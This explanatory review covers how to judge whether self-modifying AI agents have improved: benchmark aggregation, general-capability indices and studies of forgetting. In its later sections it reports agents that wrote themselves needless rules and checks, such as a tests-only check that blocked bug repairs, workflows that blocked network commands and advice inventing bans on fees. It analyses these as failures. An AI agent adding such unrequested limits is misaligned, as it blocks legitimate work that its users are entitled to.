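Even a program that always takes the first action on its list is undominated. Candidate C beats A in coding, mathematics and translation, but does worse than A in some environments, such as one that rewards one of A's mistranslations. Yampolskiy's claim that every change brings a loss somewhere is therefore true of changes in behaviour, if such environments count. The theorem does not cover B's gain in speed, because two programs that always choose the same actions count as the same agent.

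### What survives in a smaller class

Considering only finite environments does not exclude the ones used in the proof, because they need only finitely many internal states. The result therefore still holds for the class of all finite environments whose state the agent can only partly see.

An agent can overcome a poor choice of initial weights when no mistake is permanent. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, which contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it can always get back to a state it has left. In the buddy environments, by contrast, after one wrong action the agent gets no more reward. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem showing that, in the ergodic class, an agent that updates its beliefs as it learns and plans ever further ahead eventually does as well as the best possible agent, so its initial weights stop mattering.

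Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result about Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. If the real environment allows recovery from mistakes, the average reward per step that the agent loses compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero.

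These guarantees concern the long run, so they don't help much in choosing between two versions. Both might approach the best possible performance, but one might take a hundred times as long. An agent can even meet a weaker form of the guarantee by entering a trap, a part of the environment with poor rewards and no way out, because doing as well as possible there is easy.

A short list of declared tasks is more useful than the set of all possible tasks for judging whether software has improved. Version C dominates version A on coding, mathematics and translation because the list includes no task that rewards mistranslation, on which A might score higher.

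### Skill gained per unit of experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) rejects an absolute scale of intelligence. It compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and lift well, but the human body is not suited to the surface of Venus. Human reasoning is specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but much worse at finding the longest.

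Chollet objected to measuring skill alone, because developers can raise a program's score by building in knowledge or adding training data without making the program better at learning new things. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

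He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts this in words as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

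and he averages this over the tasks in the scope and over different courses of training. "Value" is the importance of reaching a given level of skill, which Chollet treats as subjective. "Priors" and "experience" measure the relevant information the system started with and the information it gained in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the training examples:

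H(S | R) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | R) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given R. If H(S) is 100 bits and H(S | R) is 20 bits, the difficulty is 0.2. If R already passes the test, the difficulty is 0.

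Suppose two candidates start with the same knowledge and reach a score of 70 in translation, one after 1,000 example sentences and the other after a million. They would be equal on a benchmark, but the first would score much higher on Chollet's measure. That difference matters to a team that must adapt the system to new languages, but not to a translation bureau that never plans to retrain it. Legg and Hutter raise the same issue when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but the adult can do more.

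In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) found the formal version unconvincing. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on the choice of programming language, and taking a ratio can make the effect extreme. If H(S | R) is 1 and H(S) is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so changing only the language moves the task from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest.

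Evaluators could agree on one language, but no program can calculate H for every input, or even estimate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence and thinks Chollet's approach does not really depend on the formalism. He also reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant questioned the definition, asking what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

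The basic version of Chollet's measure assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says it could be extended to continual learning. A self-modifying agent that keeps notes on earlier tasks doesn't fit this assumption, because its experience from one comparison becomes prior knowledge in the next.

To make his definition usable, Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry. He did not present the definition as the only valid one.

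### Declaring the tasks and their weights

To claim that a new version of the software is better overall, an evaluator therefore has to specify which tasks count. The evaluator also has to give each task a weight, unless the new version does at least as well as the old one on every task and better on at least one. Legg and Hutter's formula provides weights only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and Chollet's does so only after someone has set the scope and the task values.

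Judging improvement against a declared use is not arbitrary. Once a translation bureau has declared that it will use the system for contracts in six languages, whether the candidate makes fewer errors on them is a matter of fact, and the bureau can be wrong about it. The declaration can also be mistaken. If the bureau tests only short sentences but its customers send long contracts, it can discover the mismatch by looking through past orders.

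Some rankings, such as C's lead over A, hold however the declared domains are weighted. A could rank above C only on a task that rewarded A's errors, and most users can be confident they will never need such a task.

Leike and Hutter could make an agent that does nothing look almost perfect because they chose the weights to suit the agent. A developer who chooses tasks and weights after seeing the scores has much the same freedom to make the software look good. Declaring the tasks and weights before the test removes that freedom.

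## Combining scores from many domains into one verdict

After an evaluator has declared which tasks count, someone still has to turn the scores into a decision. Suppose candidate D scores 92 in coding, 72 in mathematics and 50 in translation, while the incumbent, A, scores 80, 70 and 60. Neither is better in every domain, and of four common rules for combining the scores, two rank D higher and two rank A higher.

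| Rule | A | D | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 71.3 | D |
| Domains won | 1 | 2 | D |
| Lowest score | 60 | 50 | A |
| Geometric mean | 69.5 | 69.2 | A |

With the mean, a gain in one domain can make up for an equal loss in another. If the verdict is based on the lowest score, gains in other domains can't make up for it. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, allows some compensation, but it depends on the ratio between old and new scores rather than the difference. D's geometric mean falls slightly because its loss of a sixth in translation, from 60 to 50, outweighs its gains of 15 per cent in coding and 3 per cent in mathematics.

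*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) relates the first and third rules to two ways of judging a society, by the total welfare of its members or by the welfare of the worst off. The choice between these rules depends on whether good work in one domain can make up for bad work in another. It often can for a company that mostly needs code, but not for an emergency service that has to understand callers in every language.

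The winner by geometric mean also depends on whether testers count successes or failures. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, A's error rates are 20, 30 and 40 per cent, with a geometric mean of 28.8. D's are 8, 28 and 50 per cent, with a geometric mean of 22.4. Lower is better for errors, so D now wins. The ordinary mean gives the same winner either way.

### The weights on which the verdict turns

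A weighted mean multiplies each score by the importance of its domain. If the weights for coding, mathematics and translation are w(c), w(m) and w(t), D beats A when

92 w(c) + 72 w(m) + 50 w(t) > 80 w(c) + 70 w(m) + 60 w(t)

which simplifies to

12 w(c) + 2 w(m) > 10 w(t)

If translation has less than about 16.7 per cent of the total weight, D wins however the rest is divided between coding and mathematics. If translation has more than about 54.5 per cent, A wins. Between those figures, the verdict depends on how the rest is divided. If coding and mathematics count equally, it changes from D to A when translation reaches about 41.2 per cent. Most users therefore don't need exact weights. A translation bureau, for example, only has to know that it would give translation more than about 54.5 per cent.

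Counting domains also involves weights, because testers decide where one domain ends and the next begins. If they split translation into French, German and Japanese, and D did worse than A in all three, A would win by three domains to two. Rofin and colleagues offer a version of their method that gives each group of related tasks the same total weight. D would win again if the three languages were in one group.

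### When a higher average means little

D's lead in the mean is only 1.3 points. Oh (2026), in *Position*, suggests three checks on a lead of this kind:

- the win rate, or the share of tasks on which the leader does better;
- the effect size, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains (a measure of how much they vary between tasks);
- the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would end the lead.

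Oh calls a lead fragile if the win rate is 60 per cent or less, or if either the effect size or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less. D's gains over A in the three domains are 12, 2 and −10. D wins two domains out of three, so its win rate passes, but its effect size is only 0.12, which makes the lead fragile. Removing coding would put A ahead, so the breakdown point is one third. That passes only because the breakdown point cannot be lower than one third when there are three domains.

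Candidate C's mean, 71.7, is almost the same as D's, but C's gains over A are 3, 1 and 1. Its effect size is 1.4, and it stays ahead of A whichever domains one removes.

Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. The share of fragile leads ranged from 39 per cent on HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75 per cent on a benchmark for forecasting time series. The rates are high partly because a lead counts as fragile if it fails any one check, and because leading models tend to have similar scores. On HELM MMLU, the share fell when Oh included lower-ranked models.

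On HELM MMLU, leads failed the checks about as often with all 57 subjects as with only 7. Oh accepts that a mean helps people find good models and objects only to treating a higher mean as proof of broad superiority. A lead can also be fragile even when the scores are measured precisely. More test questions would make D's three scores more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether coding matters more than translation.

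### How a series of improvements can go round in a circle

Counting the domains in which a candidate wins avoids having to compare points in coding with points in translation. But it can give misleading results for a system that changes repeatedly, such as one that adopts any candidate that beats the current version in two of three domains.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Domains won against the previous version |
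|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Z | 50 | 70 | 60 | Mathematics, translation |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 70 | Coding, translation |
| X | 70 | 60 | 50 | Coding, mathematics |

The system has accepted three improvements and is back where it started. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

Choosing whichever version wins more domains can even leave the software worse than it started. If each change also lowered the score in every domain by one point, each new version would still beat the previous one in two domains. After three changes the scores would be 67, 57 and 47, and the original X would beat the new version in every domain. A weighted mean with fixed weights prevents this, because each accepted change has to raise the same number. A team that prefers to count domains can compare candidates with older versions as well as the current one.

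Real measurements can also form cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared three language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output, counting shorter output as better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They also searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU.

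### Arrow's theorem

No other way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections around 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and at least two tasks, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all these conditions:

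- It gives a consistent overall ranking, without cycles, whatever the tasks' rankings are.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and a third model makes no difference. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single task always decides the order.

Every ranking rule therefore violates at least one condition. Majority voting between pairs of models can produce cycles. Ranking by coding alone violates non-dictatorship, because the other domains have no effect on the result. Many benchmarks use the mean win rate, which measures how often each model beats the others across all tasks, but it violates the third condition.

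For example, D beats A by two wins to one. Suppose testers add two failed candidates to the list, one scoring 75, 65 and 55 and the other 74, 64 and 54. A beats both in all three domains, which raises its total to 7 wins. D beats both only in coding and mathematics, so it has 6. A now leads, although its scores and D's have not changed. Software that tries hundreds of changes produces many failures, so its developers could alter the ranking by choosing which failures to keep on the list. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model produced real reversals of this sort in 44 of the 57 HELM MMLU subjects.

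Ranking models by their mean score avoids cycles and prevents a third model from changing the order of the other two. It can do this because it uses the sizes of the scores, which the methods covered by Arrow's theorem ignore. But it assumes that a point in one domain is comparable with a point in another. Zhang and Hardt point out that points may be easier to gain on some tasks than on others, even when all the scores run from 0 to 100.

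Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between only two versions, since there is no third version to affect their ranking or complete a cycle. With two systems, all eight voting rules that Rofin and colleagues consider amount to counting the domains each system wins, so all eight would rank D above A. With more systems, the rules can give different results. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, five of the rules ranked the same system first as the mean did. But the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher than under the mean, and two rules put it second because people had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, three of the five rules gave a different winner from the mean.

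The choice of rule also affects how a developer could cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberate training on a benchmark's data as a way of manipulating the vote. A developer could make A beat D on the mean by having it memorise enough answers to gain 5 points on any of the three tests. To win by number of domains, A would need only 3 extra points in mathematics, while 5 extra points in coding would not help.

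### Diverse tests give less stable rankings

Testing more varied domains gives a fuller picture of a system but makes the overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. They measured how much the model rankings differed between tasks in each benchmark, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings as varied as random ones. They then searched for the changes that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing how the existing models ranked on any task.

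For averaged benchmarks, the change replaced some of the correct answers in a task's key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models' scores on that task but should leave their order on it the same. If testers randomised more than a third of the answers in the coding key, D's coding lead over A would shrink from 12 points to less than 8, and A would have the higher mean.

The correlation between a benchmark's diversity and the share of model pairs that changed places was 0.96. The worst changes reversed 54 per cent of pairs in OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, but only 12 per cent in SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike (diversity 0.13). For benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt added lower-ranked models to a list of the top fifth. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, and they had to fill in some missing scores.

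These results are worst cases, since the search could randomise 99 per cent or more of a task's answers. Randomising part of a task also has the same effect as giving it less weight in the mean. For averaged benchmarks, then, the more the domains disagree, the more the ranking depends on their weights. A developer could make a benchmark stable by filling it with near-copies of one task, but it would then be a poor measure of the other domains.

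### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns, each of which guarantees that majority voting produces a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. For the first two, the guarantee holds only if the number of voters is odd.

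- In a single-peaked pattern, one can arrange the models in a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the models are in order of size, speed may favour the smallest and accuracy one of the larger ones.
- In a group-separable pattern, any set of three or more models divides into two groups, and each voter ranks one whole group above the other.
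- In the third pattern, no two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

Versions X, Y and Z fit none of these. If the rankings were single-peaked, for instance, the version in the middle of the line would never come last, but each of the three comes last in one domain.

The voters in this study were measures such as accuracy and speed on one subject, so the results do not show how often scores for coding, mathematics and translation would fit the patterns. At least one pattern held for all 57 HELM MMLU subjects in 46.5 per cent of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and did so 81 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The patterns are thus most common where the voters nearly agree and a ranking is least in doubt. Most sets of models were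 also small, and larger sets fitted the patterns less often.

In another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but 40 still gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat each of the others, even though the models below it formed a cycle. For the rest, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing within the group by whatever matters most to the user. If X, Y and Z were the only versions, the group would contain all three, and the user would again have to choose weights.

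### A general factor in test scores

Another approach is to look for one underlying ability that affects the scores in every domain. Yampolskiy proposed something like an IQ test for machines and said its results should correlate strongly with a "G-factor". The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a general factor, g, explained this pattern. In human test results, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

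Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the common pattern look stronger.

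Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies of language models, one that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number can depend on which models and tests a study includes.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, so researchers cannot simply average their scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way round this by estimating the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. Ho and colleagues used a similar method to build their single scale of ability, with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. Their formula for a model's expected score is

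score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope that describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its ability is 1 unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score 88 per cent.

A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

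Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now calculated from 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the ECI to IQ, because in both cases the assumptions of the statistical method determine the size of a point. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

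The method still gives weights to the domains, though nobody sets them directly. Suppose the three tests have equal slopes, and difficulties that make A's scores exactly what the formula predicts. The method estimates D's ability by finding the value that minimizes the sum of the squared errors in D's predicted scores. For small differences, this gives each test a weight of p(1 − p), where p is A's score as a fraction. The weights are 0.16 for coding, 0.21 for mathematics and 0.24 for translation. D's weighted gains total 12 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.21 = 2.34, and its weighted loss is 10 × 0.24 = 2.40.

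D therefore scores very slightly below A. If the three tests had been equally difficult, their weights would have been equal and D would have scored slightly above A. Neither a software company nor a translation bureau has any reason to adopt weights that depend on how close A's scores are to 50 per cent. Either way, their index scores are almost equal, although A and D differ by 12 points in coding and 10 in translation.

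### What a common factor hides

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Their formula accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, but some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the code-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

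The principal component analysis found a similar split. Models scored high on its second component, which an Epoch AI employee recognised as "Claude", if they did well on tasks requiring a series of actions on a computer but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. This component was only borderline significant.

Separate indices for each domain reveal some of these differences. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs in mathematics like a typical model rated 160 overall, but less well elsewhere. These indices cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming over the long term, because the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

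A strong general factor doesn't show that cases like D are unlikely, because the correlations come from comparing different models. Developers usually change many things between one model and the next, and may use more computation, better training methods and new data for several domains at once. Together, these changes can improve both coding and translation, even if a single change that improves coding has no effect on translation.

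Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

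Domains can be strongly correlated across models and almost unrelated across changes to one model. Suppose a score is the sum of a general part, shared by all domains, and an independent part specific to its own domain. The correlation between two domains is then

G² / (G² + S²)

where G and S are the standard deviations of the general and specific parts. If G is 20 points and S is 10 across a wide range of models, the correlation is 0.8. Small changes to a single system might have general effects with a standard deviation of 1 point and specific effects of 3 points. The correlation between their effects in two domains would be only 0.1, and a gain in coding would say little about translation. These figures are illustrative. To measure the real correlation, testers would have to make many separate changes to one system and record the effect of each in every domain.

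## When gains in one domain bring losses in another

In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four AI agents that learn by rewriting their own notes, tools or code each learn from six different sets of scientific tasks. They tested the 24 resulting versions on 20 new tasks, five each from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and the earth and space sciences. No version improved in all four domains. Three got worse in all four, and the other 21 improved in some and declined in others. If each domain had been equally likely to improve or decline, independently of the rest, the expected number of mixed results would also have been 21.

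Random variation may explain many of these changes. A reference solution scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Overall scores changed by only −3.3 to +2.6 per cent, and no overall change exceeds two standard errors, which measure how much results typically vary between test runs. Some losses within a single domain are much clearer. After HyperAgents, an agent that can also rewrite its own improver, had learned from physics tasks, its life sciences score fell from 0.499 to 0.481, or about five standard errors. But each agent learned from each set only once, and it might have learned different lessons on a second attempt.

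### How one improvement undoes another

In a neural network, the same weights usually serve many tasks, so training on a new task can overwrite what the network learned for an old one. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Learning one task can worsen performance on another even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Task 1 has the inputs 1 and 0 and the right answer is 1, so a has to be 1. Task 2 has the inputs 1 and 1 and the right answer is 3, so a + b has to be 3. Training on task 1 has left a at 1 and b at 0. When the network then trains on task 2, both weights have the same effect on the error, so gradient descent, the usual training method, raises them equally until a is 2 and b is 1. The network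 now gets task 2 right, but its answer to task 1 has changed from 1 to 2.

This loss was avoidable, because setting a to 1 and b to 2 solves both tasks. Training on a mixture of the two would find those values. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, which is to minimise

error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ F(i) · (w(i) − w*(i))²

Here w(i) is the new value of weight i, w*(i) is its value after the old task, F(i) estimates how much the weight matters to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only weight a matters to task 1, so training ends with a at 1 and b at 2. A real network may have no set of weights that performs well on every task, in which case some loss of performance is unavoidable.

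An agent can get worse at some tasks even if nobody changes its weights. Its harness contains instructions and checks that apply to every task, and a check that improves one kind of work can block another. An agent also has limited time and limited context, the amount of text its model can take in at once. If it has 60 minutes for each task and a new routine uses 15 of them, a task that used to take 50 minutes will now fail, while one that took 30 will still succeed. Notes about one domain can also leave too little context for documents needed in another.

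### Coding agents that lost the ability to repair code

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured how much an agent forgets when only its harness changes. They started with Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, and allowed changes to its prompt, tools and control logic. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed the same and also wrote the changes. They compared two methods. AHE edits the harness based on an analysis of successful and failed attempts. Meta-Harness keeps a set of harnesses that no other dominates and draws on them for new proposals.

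The agents faced three types of task: fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified), adding features (FeatureBench), and writing tests that fail on a faulty program and pass once it is fixed (SWT-Bench). Both methods worked well on a single type of task. On SWT-Bench, for example, each raised the score from 82 to 100 per cent.

The researchers then took the best harness for each of the three types of task, let it evolve for five more rounds on one of the other two types, and tested it again on the first. Performance on the first type fell sharply in almost all of the six possible combinations.

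| First learned | Then learned | Method | First task: score before | First task: score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Tests | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Repairs | Tests | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Repairs | Features | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
| Repairs | Features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Tests | Features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

Similarity between tasks cannot fully explain how much they interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interference is lower between related tasks, such as repairs and features, which both require changes to a program's source code. But after learning to write features, Meta-Harness lost about two thirds of its score on repairs and only 38 per cent of its score on tests.

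To find the causes, the researchers compared the code of the harnesses and examined 520 records of attempts. They linked 87.1 per cent of the tasks that went from pass to fail to conflicting verification rules, 8.2 per cent to conflicting workflows and 0.6 per cent to rules about time and other resources. The most damaging verification rule rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. The harness acquired this rule for SWT-Bench, where the agent should submit only tests, but the rule made it impossible to pass bug-repair tasks, which require changes to other files.

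They also added one example of each conflict to the best repair harness, to see what it did by itself.

| Harness | Repairs completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best repair harness | 96% | 246 seconds |
| With the tests-only check | 0% | 416 seconds |
| With the workflow for features | 66% | 822 seconds |
| With the time rules for features | 96% | 440 seconds |

The workflow for features led the agent to explore at length unnecessarily and blocked network commands such as `git` and `pip`, which cut it off from useful outside resources. The time rules did not reduce the number of successes, but each task had a one-hour limit. A 79 per cent increase in average time might have caused failures under a tighter limit.

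In one version of the experiment, a harness did learn to handle two types of task. SWT-Bench originally phrased all its requests in the same way, and Meta-Harness added a rule that required tests for requests with that phrasing and source code for the rest. After the researchers reworded the requests, Meta-Harness stopped writing such rules. The change was reasonable, because a rule that depends on a stock phrase would fail on ordinary requests. But the earlier success suggests that the forgetting was avoidable. A program that kept both specialised harnesses, and could reliably tell a request for a repair from a request for a test, could have scored 96 per cent on one and 100 per cent on the other.

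The study used only 50 tasks each for repairs and tests, and 30 for features, so one task changes a score by 2 or 3.3 percentage points. Chance cannot explain a fall from 94 to 32 per cent, but it could explain smaller differences between directions. The starting scores probably overstate the agents' general ability, because the agents had learned from the same tasks and the researchers picked the best harness from several rounds. OpenAI's audit implies that about 8 of every 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have seriously faulty tests, yet the best repair harness failed only 2.

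The experiment also used one model and the researchers' own adaptations of both methods. Neither method checked its changes against the earlier type of task. Zhao and colleagues assume the losses would carry over to longer sequences of tasks but did not test this.

### Lessons applied outside their scope

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, studied a milder kind of change, in which an agent writes itself a file of advice. Their benchmark simulates 24 business settings, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. Each setting has its own hidden rules, such as which customers take priority, and the test tasks combine rules that an agent could work out from the training tasks. In one condition the agent saw the correct answers to the training tasks, and in another it saw only the scores of its own attempts, over three rounds. Learning from correct answers raised four agents'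 average scores on new tasks in the same setting by 5.2 to 16.4 points.

The researchers took advice from each of three settings (customer quotes, procurement and investment) and tested it on the other two. Advice based on correct answers lowered the score in five of the six transfers, by as much as 5 points. Advice based on scores raised it in three, by as much as 6.5 points, and never lowered it by more than 1 point. The advice an agent learned from its scores on customer quotes helped more with investment (5.9 points) than with customer quotes (2.6 points).

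Zhou and colleagues suggest that correct answers lead an agent to overfit to the training setting, while feedback on its own attempts teaches more general skills. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because with only five test tasks in a setting, a 25-point change on one task moves the average by 5 points.

The case studies explain the losses more convincingly. In a court administration setting, an agent scored 48.4 per cent without advice and 39.8 per cent with advice it had written from correct answers. The advice turned facts about particular tasks into general rules. For instance, it listed certain fees as never to be charged because they were missing from several training answers. It also treated reporting more conflicts between records as safer. On one task, the right answer contained seven conflicts, but the advice encouraged the agent to report nine. The agent scored 17.8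 per cent on that task with the advice and 40 per cent without it.

HyperAgents made a similar mistake in Xu and colleagues' experiment. While learning from modelling tasks, it had stored a rule to choose the simplest model whenever several had nearly the same validation score (the score on data set aside for checking). This protected it from overfitting. In a new task, it had to predict the flow of carbon dioxide through a year from weather records. It had only three earlier years for validation, so the scores were too imprecise to separate the models, and the rule applied. In two of three runs, it submitted the historical average for each month and time of day, which ignored the weather. All three runs scored below every run of the original agent.

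A lesson can also be more useful outside the domain where an agent learned it. An agent called EvoScientist learned from chemistry tasks to make its validation resemble the final test. Its chemistry score hardly changed, but its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541. The gain came from two tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data. The agent now checked its models for these tasks on the same kind of prediction.

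If lessons do harm when an agent applies them too widely, recording their limits should help. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It turns a lesson into a reusable skill only if earlier results support it, and stores each skill with the conditions for using it. An agent with this system solved 53.9 per cent of a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 38.5 per cent for an agent with no long-term memory and 34.6 per cent for one with a single undivided store of past experience. The undivided store was also worse than no memory in two of the other four domains. Removing only the filter that checks whether a skill applies lowered the full system's scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the domain.

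### Rare losses and temporary ones

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, looked for forgetting in agents that trade in simulated markets. Each agent learned from two episodes in one kind of market, such as one with a steady trend, and then from three episodes in other kinds. The researchers tested the agent on the first kind of market before and after those three episodes. They tried eight methods of updating an agent's memories or skills and compared the results with those of an agent that learned nothing.

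Performance fell on between 10.6 and 24.1 per cent of the learning paths, depending on the method. It also fell on 23.6 per cent of the paths for the agent that learned nothing, and those falls can only have been ordinary variation.

| Agent | Paths on which performance fell | Average loss, all paths | Average loss, worst tenth of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 0.26 | 2.4 |
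| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.8 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.7 |

SkillOpt's performance fell slightly less often than the non-learning agent's, but its worst losses were much larger. SkillX forgot little, but it had also learned little of general use, and it did slightly worse than the non-learning agent in less familiar markets. SkillBoost improved on average between the two tests, although its performance fell on about a fifth of the paths.

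The sizes of these losses are less certain than the pattern. The share of paths with a loss, multiplied by the average size of those losses, should equal the average loss over all paths. For the agent that learned nothing, the published figures give a product of 0.73, but the average is listed as 0.93.

Losses can also be temporary. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed AHE, one of the two methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, through five passes over 80 training tasks. The tasks mixed command-line work with very hard questions in mathematics and physics. The agent solved 34 tasks at the start and 43 at the end, gaining 13 and losing 4. After the fourth pass, however, it solved only 6, because an edit had broken the way the harness put messages together. The fifth pass repaired the fault. Neither a test after the fourth pass alone nor a comparison of the first and last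 versions would have shown that the agent collapsed and then recovered.

The agent's score also rose on tasks it had not seen before, from 40.0 to 49.1 per cent on 55 tasks of the same kinds and from 22.5 to 28.8 per cent on 80 questions in computer science and engineering. Another agent, which learned only from exam questions, had improved by the third pass but ended with a score of zero on every test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the mixture of tasks made recovery easier, because command-line tasks expose faults in an agent's tools that exam questions do not.

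A mixture does not guarantee recovery, however. The researchers repeated the mixed experiment with different numbers of tasks between edits. With 20 or 40 tasks the agent finished above its starting score on unseen tasks, but with 10 or 80 it finished about 15 points below. They ran each setting only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The most favourable results come from Tang and colleagues, who found gains in all six transfers they tried. In each case, one agent learned in a first domain and then in a second, while another learned only in the second. The agent that had learned in both scored between 2.6 and 5.1 points higher in the second domain. But the researchers did not test it again in the first domain, so it could have forgotten as much there as the coding agents did.

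That agent also had more practice in total, so the gain may not have depended on which domain came first. The smallest gains could come from solving just one more task. The paper's scores for writing code are consistent with a test of 39 tasks, on which one more success adds 2.56 points.

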